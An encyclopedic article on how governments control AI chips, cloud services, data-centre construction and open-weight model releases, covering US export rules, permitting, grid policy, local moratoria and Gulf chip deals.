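# Government control of AI cloud services, data centres and open-weight model releases

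## Chips, data centres, cloud services and model weights as things a government can control

Government control of AI cloud services, data centres and open-weight models is the body of law and policy by which states decide who may build large computing facilities, who may rent the machines inside them, and who may use or publish the resulting AI models. It is newer and less settled than the control of AI chips. The United States has restricted exports of the most capable chips to China since 2022. Chips suit export controls because they are physical objects that someone has to buy and ship. But much AI work runs on chips that the user never owns or sees. A company can rent processors in another country for a few weeks, and anyone with a good internet connection can download a published model.

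Governments began with hardware because AI needs a lot of it. The compute (processing power) used to train or run notable AI systems grew about 350-million-fold over thirteen years, doubling roughly every six months, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on regulating AI through its hardware. The computing power a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers bought more chips to make up the difference. They had few suppliers to choose from when the paper came out, as Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre AI processors and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, made most of the world's most advanced AI chips.

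### One training run, four layers

Trinity Large, a language model from the developer Arcee, is a useful example because the company described the hardware used to train it. Arcee used 2,048 B300s, a recent Nvidia data-centre chip, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). The chips were so new that some kept producing errors until firmware updates reduced the problem. Chips are the bottom layer of the four, and the only one that customs officers could physically intercept.

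Two thousand chips need a building with a lot of power and cooling. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites an Nvidia figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, an older Nvidia chip. At that rate, Arcee's cluster would have drawn about 2.6 megawatts before cooling, and B300s draw more than H100s. Most data centres run by the largest cloud companies have a capacity above 100 megawatts, so the cluster would still have used only a small part of one.

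A company called Prime Intellect managed the machines for Arcee, whose engineers brought their own training software, a modified version of a framework called TorchTitan. Prime Intellect's role here is the cloud layer, which can itself involve several companies, because the owner of the building, the owner of the chips and the firm that signs up the customer may all be different.

The last layer is the model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Together with the model's architecture, they make up the working model, and they are stored in files that fit on ordinary storage drives. A developer can offer a hosted model, keeping the weights on its servers while users send requests and receive answers over the internet. It can also release an open-weight model by publishing the files for anyone to download and run. Users can then retrain the model, remove its safeguards or run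 it on a machine with no network connection.

### What a cloud provider rents out

Lawyers and officials usually sort cloud services into three models defined by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published as Special Publication 800-145, distinguishes the models by how much the customer controls.

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the rental of raw processing, storage and networking. The customer can "deploy and run arbitrary software", including an operating system, while the provider keeps control of the underlying machines. A developer that rents bare chips to train a model from scratch is an IaaS customer, and Arcee's arrangement appears to be an example.

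With platform as a service (PaaS), the customer brings software or a model, and the provider supplies the operating system, programming libraries and tools for running it. In AI, this might be a managed training service, where the customer uploads data and settings and the provider's software divides the work among the chips.

With software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses a browser or a programming interface to access a finished program that runs on the provider's machines. The customer controls at most a few personal settings. Chatbots are a familiar example, and a business also uses SaaS when it sends its documents to a hosted model for summarising.

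The categories of cloud service overlap. Many companies that sell access to a hosted model also let customers fine-tune it, that is, train it further on their own data, so a product that began as SaaS then serves partly as PaaS. The overlap matters because legislators write these categories into law. A US Senate bill on remote access to chips covers only IaaS, using NIST's definition. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, points out in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that a customer who trained the same model on a managed platform would fall outside the bill.

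Mell and Grance also list the features that define a cloud service, and some of them matter a good deal to a regulator. Customers can get server time without dealing with anyone at the provider. They generally do not know exactly where the machines are, though they may be able to choose a country or a particular data centre. The provider meters what they use, typically to bill them.

### How American export control works

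The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for US controls on exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. It gives the president broad authority over these goods and, unlike the statutes before it, has no expiry date. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) explains that the previous statute lapsed in 2001, after which the system ran on a presidential declaration of national emergency. The State Department licenses munitions, the Treasury handles sanctions, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use goods through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

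The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover everything inside the United States, American goods wherever they are, and certain foreign goods that contain enough American content or are made using American technology. A chip made in a Taiwanese factory can therefore need an American licence.

A firm that wants to sell such a chip abroad starts with the Commerce Control List. The list has ten categories, from nuclear materials (0) to aerospace (9), each divided into the same five groups, lettered A to E: equipment, test and production equipment, materials, software, and technology. BIS's *§ 738.2 Commerce Control List (CCL) structure* explains the classification numbers built from these categories and groups. Advanced AI chips are classified as 3A090. The 3 stands for electronics, the A for equipment and components, and 090 falls in the range for national-security controls. For a while,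 some model weights were also classified, as 4E091, in the technology group of the computers category.

After classifying a good, the exporter checks its destination. For most goods, this means using the Commerce Country Chart, a table that works with the list to show whether a sale to a given country needs a licence (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). For AI chips, BIS has written groups of countries, including China, directly into the regulations. A separate licence may also be needed after the first sale, either to send the chip from one foreign country to another (a reexport) or to hand it to a new user in the same country (an in-country transfer).

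Some controls depend on the buyer or the purpose rather than the item's classification number. Under end-use controls, an exporter needs a licence if it knows the buyer will do certain things, such as supply a foreign military intelligence service. The Commerce Department can also impose such a requirement on a single company through a private notice called an "is-informed letter". It did this in 2026 to the AI developer Anthropic over two of its hosted models.

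The Entity List names foreign companies, people and addresses that the government reasonably believes to be involved in activities against American security or foreign policy, or at serious risk of becoming involved. Anyone who sends them the goods specified in their entry needs a licence, and most of the usual exceptions don't apply. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, generally decides what goes on the list. In September 2025 BIS extended these limits to companies at least half owned by companies on the list. It soon suspended that change, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

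The export control system already covers some intangible things, including software and technical know-how. It also treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. In each case, though, somebody receives the software or the knowledge. A person who runs a job on a remote chip receives neither the chip nor its design, and BIS has not treated such use as an export in its advisory opinions, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

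The controls on AI chips date from October 2022, and BIS has widened them several times since. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips that also covered certain model weights. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The current rule is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. It formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. It also removes the classification for model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Chips going to American-owned companies are exempt if whoever exports or transfers them files certain reports. The rule also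 introduces an end-use control on data centres that rent out significant compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Its text uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" because an executive order replaced the term.

### Five questions about each layer

How far these controls can reach depends on practical facts about what the government is trying to control. The table lists the weights of hosted and open-weight models separately because these facts are nearly opposite for the two.

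| | Chip | Data centre | Cloud service | Weights of a hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone count it? | Yes, one by one | Yes, if it is large | Yes, the provider meters it | Yes, while every copy stays in house | No |
| Can a government learn where it is? | At the sale; afterwards only by checking | Usually | The machines, through the provider; the customer, less surely | Yes, through the provider | No |
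| Can someone shut out one person? | Yes, by refusing the sale | Yes, the operator can | Yes, if the provider knows who the customer is | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Can someone withdraw access later? | Hardly, once the chip is abroad | Yes, the operator or the host state can | Yes, at once | Yes, at once, barring theft | No |
| Who can see how people use it? | Whoever operates it | The operator; outsiders see a building | The provider, in more or less detail | The provider, request by request | Only the person running the copy |

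*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* contains a similar comparison. It rates compute high for detectability, excludability (how easily one can keep people out) and quantifiability, while it rates a trained model medium for excludability and low for the other two. The "medium" is best read as an average of the last two columns.

By the criteria in the table, a government can control chips well until they are delivered. After that, the seller's records go out of date. BIS justified the new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries by citing a higher than normal risk of diversion, which implies that a shipping address is weak evidence of where a chip ends up. A government can forbid resale and refuse the buyer any more chips, but it has no ordinary means of recovering those already delivered.

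A large data centre is much harder to hide. It can cover several football fields, needs permits and a power allocation, and is visible on satellite images. The 2024 paper cites an estimate of only about 140 sites in the 100-megawatt class in 2023. It acknowledges that an operator could put one underground or inside another industrial plant, though nobody had yet shown this for an AI supercomputer, and that developers might learn to spread a training run over many smaller sites. A more immediate problem is that an inspector who finds the building still learns very little about the work inside. Most data centres that host AI also host other things, and only the operator can tell them apart. Arcee's run used only a few megawatts and would not have been noticeable from the road.

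Rented chips are in principle easier to control than sold ones, because the cloud provider can measure their use and cut a customer off by closing a network connection. An hour of compute used by one customer is also unavailable to any other. The weak point is identifying customers, since people who can sign up for a service without speaking to anyone can also sign up through a subsidiary or a reseller. The provider always knows how much compute a customer has used, but what else it can see depends on the service. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer controls the operating system and everything above it, so the provider may not know whether the chips are training a language model or simulating the weather. With software as a service (SaaS), the provider runs the program and handles each request.

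Published weights fail every test because copying them costs almost nothing. Removing the file from the original website leaves every earlier download in place. The 2024 paper compares this with the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, too few for anyone to notice. A hosted model is safe from this only as long as nobody steals its weights, since a thief could copy and run them just like someone who had downloaded an open model.

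An export licence applies at a single moment, when a known seller is about to ship a countable item to a known buyer. A data centre never crosses a border, so a government has to control the building permit if the site is at home, or the chips going in if it is abroad. The November 2026 rule controls the chips. BIS (2026) announced it as a way to align protections on remote access with those on physical shipment, but the licence still attaches to the hardware, and the exporter needs one only if it knows the data centre will serve certain kinds of customers. If the data centre takes on such customers later, the duty to get a licence passes to its owner or operator. The rule therefore depends on cloud companies finding out who their customers are and who owns them. A chip seller does this once per sale, but a cloud company would have to keep doing it for as long as the account is open.

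Anyone can download published weights, so there is no buyer for a government to check. The government can intervene before the developer releases the file. After that, it can mainly control the hardware, because serving a popular model to thousands of users takes thousands of chips in a data centre. That control does not extend to someone running a single copy.

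## Permission to build and run a data centre at home

A data centre on a government's own territory needs no export licence, but it does need land, electricity and, in most designs, water for cooling, and public bodies have some control over each. A local planning authority decides whether the data centre can be built. Under a regulator's rules, a grid company decides when the site gets power and how much its owner pays towards new lines. Environmental agencies license the backup generators and any water that the operator takes from rivers or the ground. After the site opens, the operator's main continuing duties are to protect it, report cyber incidents and disclose its energy use.

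These bodies have little to do with the computing, which only the operator can see. Domestic rules can therefore affect where and how fast companies build data centres, and how much the centres cost, but the operator can still run any lawful job on the machines.

Many of the rules apply only above a certain size, usually measured in megawatts. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was xAI's Colossus 2, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power, according to the research group Epoch AI in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026). IT power covers only the computing equipment, so if cooling and electrical losses add a fifth, a site of that size needs more than 1,100 megawatts in total. Arcee's training cluster was several hundred times smaller.

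### Federal permits and federal land in the United States

The main presidential measure is Executive Order 14318 of July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. It covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work, and the things they depend on, such as power lines, gas turbines and chips. A project qualifies for faster treatment if it adds more than 100 megawatts of load, its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. Every data centre the order covers already meets the first condition, so the $500 million condition matters mostly for suppliers, such as turbine factories.

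Much of the order is about environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of their major actions, which can include granting a permit or funding a project. The order directs agencies to find or create "categorical exclusions", which are classes of action that skip the full study. It also presumes that federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a review. In addition, it puts projects on a public permitting timetable and directs the Environmental Protection Agency to help speed up permits by changing its air, water and waste regulations.

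Under the order, the Interior and Energy departments are also to authorise building on federal sites they identify, and the Defense Department may lease out land on military bases. The Energy Department named four of its own sites in July 2025, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory. As landlord, the federal government has far more say over what happens on these sites than on private land.

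The order remains in force, and Congress has since passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026. The act speeds up federal permits for power plants and other infrastructure. Its direct effect on data centres is limited because they typically need no federal permit (Hunter, 2026, *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*). The federal government has mostly sped up its own part of a process that states, counties and towns control.

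### Connecting to the grid, and who pays

The federal government has more authority over electricity, though it shares this with the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales, while states regulate retail sales and decide where power plants go. A large data centre involves both federal and state regulators because it strains the transmission network but usually buys its electricity at retail.

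In June 2026 FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or change their rules for large users within 60 days. It asked them to consider faster connection studies, ways to stop costs from shifting to other transmission customers, data centres located next to their own power plants, and new kinds of service for users who can cut their demand when the grid is short of power. The orders did not themselves change any operator's tariff (its published prices and terms), according to the law firm Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. Some operators had already started changing their rules; FERC approved a special study process for very large loads at the Southwest Power Pool in January, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026).

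PJM, the grid operator for a region that runs from New Jersey to Illinois and includes Virginia, had the most trouble. It proposed that in a shortage, large users that had not arranged matching new generation would lose power before others did. On 9 October FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that the curtailment rules intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM and other major grid operators filed new proposals on 16 November. PJM now wants to study requests from large users and power plants in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A developer who applied in early December could not yet be sure which rules would govern the connection.

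Congress acted faster on costs, probably because voters care about their bills. BAAJA requires new AI data centres to cover the electricity costs they add, according to Associated Press' *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays* (2026). The version that passed the Senate directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their power and the grid upgrades they need, according to Edwards' *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (2026). Utilities would also have to report separately how much electricity they sell to data centres. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, cited a consultancy's estimate that the industry would contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, about $35 billion more than under existing policy. The real figure will depend on how regulators write the rules. Some environmental groups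 still opposed the bill. A campaigner at Oil Change International called it "a massive giveaway to the data center industry" and argued that it would bring more fossil fuel onto the grid.

The firmest obligations are in state-approved tariffs. The White House has a "ratepayer protection pledge" for technology companies, and Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge* describes the new utility tariffs for data centres as essentially a binding version of that pledge. Virginia's regulator approved such a tariff for the utility Dominion Energy in November 2025. From January 2027, customers that use 25 megawatts or more must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 per cent of the network capacity and 60 per cent of the generating capacity they reserve, even if they use less. This is meant to protect households from paying for lines and power plants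 that a data centre requested but didn't need.

### State and local moratoria

Many local governments paused data centre construction while the federal government was trying to speed it up. The Digital Infrastructure Governance & Society lab, affiliated with the University of Virginia, had reviewed more than 300 local moratoria in force across 45 states by early November 2026, according to Hunter. Adoption peaked in the summer, with 73 new moratoria in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, then fell to 28 in September. The moratoria usually last one year. Several Californian cities and counties began with 45-day emergency pauses, then extended them by months or years.

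Residents who opposed data centres mainly cited utility rates, water and higher costs. In a Gallup survey in March 2026, 71 per cent of American adults opposed an AI data centre in their area. In the November elections, voters approved 33 of the 34 ballot measures to restrict data centres and rejected all 13 that favoured them. Some of these measures will outlast any moratorium. Janesville, Wisconsin, now requires a public vote on projects above $450 million at a former car-factory site, and two communities in Kansas banned high-impact data centres.

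New York is the only state with a statewide pause on large new data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 14 July 2026, and it stops new projects that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Maine's legislature approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. New York's pause lasts one year, and AI advocates worry that it will embolden Democrats elsewhere, Long and Webb (2026) report in *'I wouldn't call it panic'*. In early December a bill with stringent rules for data centres was on its way to Hochul, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

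Legislators in other states have also become less supportive of the data-centre industry. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) reports that bills to create or increase incentives for data centres fell from about 32 per cent of the data-centre bills reviewed in 2025 to 11 per cent in 2026.

Many moratoria will expire between December 2026 and the summer of 2027, when each council will have to extend its pause, replace it with permanent rules or start taking applications again. Some places, including Oshkosh in Wisconsin and Broken Arrow in Oklahoma, adopted moratoria when they had no project pending, so the number of moratoria overstates how much construction has stopped.

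### Europe: reporting, security and the Irish grid

The European Union's main rule for data centres, in the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, requires owners and operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their energy performance every year. The figures include electricity and water use, waste heat and the share of renewable energy, and they go into a European database that the public sees mostly in aggregate. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. A cluster the size of Arcee's, at about five times the threshold, would have to report, but the report would not show what its chips had computed.

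In April 2025 the European Commission also set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It announced a Cloud and AI Development Act to help reach that goal, partly by simplifying permits for resource-efficient sites. The act, which also covers sovereign cloud services, is not yet in force, and national and local authorities still grant permits under their own laws.

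Britain has gone further on security. In September 2024 the government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, the status that energy and water systems have. Designation brings closer contact with the security agencies and government help in a serious incident, but it does not itself require a licence or create legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would impose duties on data centres with an IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own use. Operators would have to manage risks to their systems and give a first notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a full one within 72. Much of the detail depends on later regulations. These provisions aim to keep the service running and secure, so an operator could comply fully while a customer trained a dangerous model.

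The British government uses AI Growth Zones to encourage data centre construction. It chooses areas with land and the prospect of a large power supply, and asks for at least 500 megawatts by 2030. It offers help with planning and grid connections, but developers in a zone still need planning permission. The first zone was at Culham in Oxfordshire.

Ireland shows how a country can limit data centres through grid connections alone. Data centres used 22 per cent of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5 per cent in 2015. In 2021 the energy regulator told the network companies to consider whether an applicant was in a congested area and could generate its own power, and new connections around Dublin largely stopped. A policy introduced in December 2025 allowed new connections again, on the condition that a new data centre provides generation or storage to match its demand, on site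 or nearby. After a transition period, it must also meet 80 per cent of its annual demand with new Irish renewable power. PJM had tried a related approach with its curtailment plan, but the Irish regulator could act more easily because it is responsible for the whole national system, while American law divides the same decisions between FERC and the states.

### China's siting policy

China's central government plans the location of data centres as industrial policy. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, launched in 2022, designates eight national computing hubs. Four are in or near the population centres of Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu-Chongqing. The others are in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, where land and power are cheaper. Work that can tolerate a delay, such as storage and much AI training, is supposed to go west, while services that need a fast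 response stay near their users. Officials also set efficiency limits for new sites, which give them grounds to reject wasteful projects in the east.

Beijing has also used its role as a funder to control which chips data centres install. In November 2025, Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. This rule goes beyond control of land and power because it affects what a data centre can compute and how well, but it does not specify which models the operator must train.

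### A 300-megawatt site in Virginia and in England

The table lists the main approvals a company would need to build a 300-megawatt data centre in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, and in England. A data centre of that size would have about a quarter of the total load of a site like Colossus 2. The times are legal limits where they exist and rough estimates otherwise.

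| What the site needs | Northern Virginia | England |
|---|---|---|
| Land use | County board of supervisors; up to 12 months for a rezoning, longer if the applicant agrees | Local planning authority; 16 weeks with an environmental assessment, often extended; or a minister, about 16 months after the application |
| Grid connection | The utility, with PJM planning the wider network; up to seven years | The national system operator and the network company; often several years |
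| New high-voltage line, if needed | State Corporation Commission; about a year | A minister, for longer overhead lines; over a year |
| Backup generators | State environmental agency; some months, or up to a year for a major source of pollution | Environment Agency; some months |
| Water and sewerage | Local utility, by contract; no fixed period | Water company, by contract; some months more for a licence to draw water directly |
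| Building on wetlands, if any | Army Corps of Engineers; 45 days under a general permit, much longer for an individual one | Mostly part of the planning decision |
| Training or running AI models | No approval | No approval |

The company can pursue most of these at the same time, so the slowest one determines when the data centre can open. In both places that is likely to be the power connection. The seven-year figure comes from Dominion, which warned in 2024 that sites above 100 megawatts could wait that long. England's ministerial route has been open to data centres only since January 2026. It takes the planning decision away from the local council but does not shorten the wait for power.

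At 300 megawatts, the Virginia project easily qualifies under the July 2025 order. But of the decisions in the table, a federal agency makes only the one on wetlands, which a developer can often avoid by building on dry land. The state's air permit is also based on federal standards. In another state, local politics could matter more than anything in the table. The project would be six times the threshold for New York's statewide pause, and in any of the roughly 300 places with a moratorium, it might not get a hearing until 2027.

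A company that cannot wait for the grid can generate its own power, which makes the air permit much more important. xAI did this at its first Colossus site in Memphis, where it ran gas turbines for about a year before the county health department granted a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. The data centre was already training models by then. xAI said the turbines were temporary and had not needed a permit, while environmental groups said the company was violating the Clean Air Act.

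### Could building permits become a lever over AI?

Some politicians want to slow AI itself by restricting data centre construction. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres, arguing that it would give democracy a chance to catch up with the technology. The idea has some logic, because the most capable models need large buildings. A developer needs permission before starting to build one, and a government can refuse it without understanding the model. In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Turner Lee and West argue for holding the companies accountable instead.

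The moratoria adopted so far are weak evidence for Sanders's idea, because most of them respond to complaints about bills and water. A developer can meet those complaints by bringing its own power and recycling its cooling water, without making the models it trains any safer. The United States also has roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so 300 moratoria cover under 1 per cent of them. Some of the 300 are in places that developers badly want, but a company that one county turns away can usually try another. A ban on new sites would also not stop training in data centres that are already open, because American zoning law generally lets a lawful use continue when the rules change.

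A county would also struggle to attach conditions about AI to a permit. The state gives it zoning power to manage things such as traffic, noise and safety on the land. A requirement to test a model for dangerous capabilities would be hard to defend on those grounds, and the county would have nobody to check the results.

The federal government has a better legal basis for setting conditions where it owns the land or provides the money. It tried this once, in President Biden's Executive Order 14141 of January 2025, which offered federal sites for large AI data centres on terms that included security standards and evaluations of the national-security risks of models developed there. The July 2025 order revoked it but still lets agencies set terms for the use of their land, so a later administration could bring such conditions back without a new statute. They would bind only companies that chose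 to build on federal land.

Singapore has come closer to choosing who may build. It paused new data centres in 2019, and when it reopened applications in 2022 it made companies compete for a small amount of capacity. In 2023 it picked four winners, for about 80 megawatts in all, based on their energy efficiency and what they would bring to the economy. It could in principle have added a test of how the applicants develop AI. Texas has a way to switch off large data centres once they are running. Under a 2025 law, new electricity users of 75 megawatts or more must be able to cut their demand or disconnect when the grid operator orders it in an emergency. The law allows such orders only to protect the grid.

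A government could use a permit to control AI only if the permit lasted as long as the data centre. A building permit is decided once, before anyone knows which models the site will train, and the tenants may change every few months. The closest precedent is the operating licence that nuclear plants hold, which a regulator can suspend if the operator breaks its terms. Congress has not passed a law requiring such licences for data centres, and no American agency is responsible for inspecting the AI work inside them. A licence would also have to cover existing sites and apply in every state. Even then, a developer could rent computing power in another country.

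## Conditions on data centres abroad

The United States can influence how data centres in places such as Abu Dhabi and Johor are run because it can refuse to license the export of chips to them, even though it has no control over their building permits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can make a chip licence conditional on guards, inspections and limits on who may use the machines. The operator accepts these terms because it wants the chips and will probably want more in a few years.

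### Approving a data centre in advance

Since 2007 BIS has run a validated end user (VEU) programme, under which it vets a foreign company once and then lets suppliers ship to it without a licence for each order. Until 2024 the programme covered only sites in China and India, many of them run by semiconductor companies. In October 2024 BIS added a version for data centres and set out its terms in the Federal Register (2024). This version was open to data centres in any country for which advanced chips needed a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

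A company in Riyadh, for example, could request approval itself or have its chip supplier do so, but the Saudi government also had to give the Commerce and State departments assurances about the safe use of the technology. The company had to say which controlled items it needed and why, where it would keep them, and who its current and potential customers were, unless the law prevented it from naming those customers. It also had to disclose any dealings with military organisations or with anyone on the Entity List.

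Much of the application was about security. The company had to describe how it protected each site, which employees could reach the machines, how it logged activity and how it managed its tenants' access. It also had to estimate how much compute each use would need. Its supply-chain plan had to exclude equipment from China, so an operator that wanted Nvidia processors could not connect them with Huawei switches.

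The committee that manages the Entity List also decides who joins the programme, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. For data centres, it considered the applicant's compliance record, its ability to prevent misuse of its computing power, its willingness to admit American inspectors, and the host country's own export controls. If the committee agreed, the bureau sent a letter listing the approved items and any conditions. A condition might bar people working for countries of concern, or cap the computing power the operator could sell to customers from those countries.

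Approval let suppliers ship most of the controlled items a data centre needs, including chips, without individual licences. The operator could move chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites, and it needed separate permission to send them abroad.

Every six months the operator had to report its inventory, how it was using its compute, and what each customer was using that compute for. American officials could review the records on site, and BIS could suspend or revoke the approval. These terms made the approval much closer to an operating licence than anything an American county issues to a data centre. But the reports came from the operator, and a customer could start and finish a training run between two of them.

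If BIS later decided that a chip no longer needed a licence for that country, the operator was no longer bound by the conditions on chips it already had. BIS expected the rule to lead to only about ten applications. A company it turned down could still apply for ordinary licences.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a much broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence for advanced chips going to any country, with exceptions for favoured countries and companies.

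BIS argued that lists of risky countries were not enough, because Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in places where exports needed no licence. It also accepted that exports had benefits, since foreign companies could find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and American developers might need large clusters abroad. It therefore designed the rule to steer the biggest clusters towards low-risk countries and well-guarded sites.

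The AI diffusion rule sorted countries into three groups, which commentators called tiers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, 18 allies, including Britain, France and Japan, were exempt from the chip restrictions, about 120 countries faced caps, and adversaries such as China and Russia could not buy the chips. Low-risk orders of up to 1,700 chips needed no licence.

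BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800. The default cap for a country in the middle tier was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents. A government that reached a security agreement with Washington could double its country's cap.

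Companies could get past these caps by becoming validated end users, and the rule split the data-centre programme in two for this purpose.

A universal validated end user had to be based in the United States or one of the 18 allies. One approval let it build data centres in any country outside the barred group, as long as it kept at least 75 per cent of its AI compute in the United States and allied countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States. A company with a million H100-equivalents could have put at most 250,000 outside the United States and allied countries, with no more than 70,000 of those in any one country, such as Malaysia.

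National validated end users could be based in a middle-tier country and needed separate approval for each country. Each could install up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents per country by the end of 2027. That was more than six times a country's default cap, so approval would have mattered far more than the cap to a large Emirati or Indian company.

Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, industry and American partners and allies had protested against it. BIS now said that the rule burdened companies and had downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status.

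The main disagreement was over what a capped country would do. Opponents expected it to buy Chinese chips and then stay with Chinese suppliers. Supporters doubted that China had many to sell, and the head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That estimate weakens the argument that capped countries would have switched immediately, but it is little help in predicting Chinese supply in 2028. BIS never enforced the caps, so there is no trade data to show which side was right.

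### What replaced it

The rule was neither enforced nor repealed for 18 months, until the November 2026 rule on remote access replaced it. According to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule.

The replacement for the Diffusion Rule has no tiers or national caps. It requires licences for advanced chips going to three existing groups of countries, which include China, the Gulf states and much of Central Asia, and to five countries that BIS added, including Malaysia and Singapore. Poland and India, which both faced caps under the Diffusion Rule, are not among these countries. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips, an important part of the older system.

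To use the exemption for American-owned companies, suppliers have had to file monthly reports since 1 December, according to Gayed (2026) in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter. The exemption covers only the five added countries, not the Gulf, so Microsoft can receive chips in Johor without a licence for the destination but still needs one in Abu Dhabi.

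Gayed also reports that BIS removed the data-centre VEU framework from the regulations. If so, foreign operators can no longer apply for standing approval and must rely on ordinary licences, with whatever conditions BIS attaches. The rule could still change, because BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

Concern about chip diversion in South-East Asia predates the rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company, for example, made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have ended up in China.

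### The Gulf campuses

After dropping the caps, the Trump administration negotiated with individual governments, and its largest agreements were in the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, several times that of Colossus 2. The Emirati technology group G42 is building the campus, and American companies are to operate much of its computing capacity.

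Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the country import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres there. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a year's allowance would need roughly a gigawatt, and the full campus could hold about 2.5 million chips.

The first large project on the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The companies planned to open its first 200 megawatts in 2026.

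In Saudi Arabia the main buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 it announced plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years and to build a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI. Under the Saudi announcements, American companies got particular projects instead of a fixed share of the chips.

The licences announced by the end of 2025 were much smaller than these plans.

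| Project or company | Plan | Publicly known licences |
|---|---|---|
| G42, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW campus; reportedly 100,000 chips a year for G42 itself | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s or equivalent |
| Microsoft, UAE | $15.2 billion of spending from 2023 to 2029 | The equivalent of 21,500 A100s, already installed, and 60,400 more |
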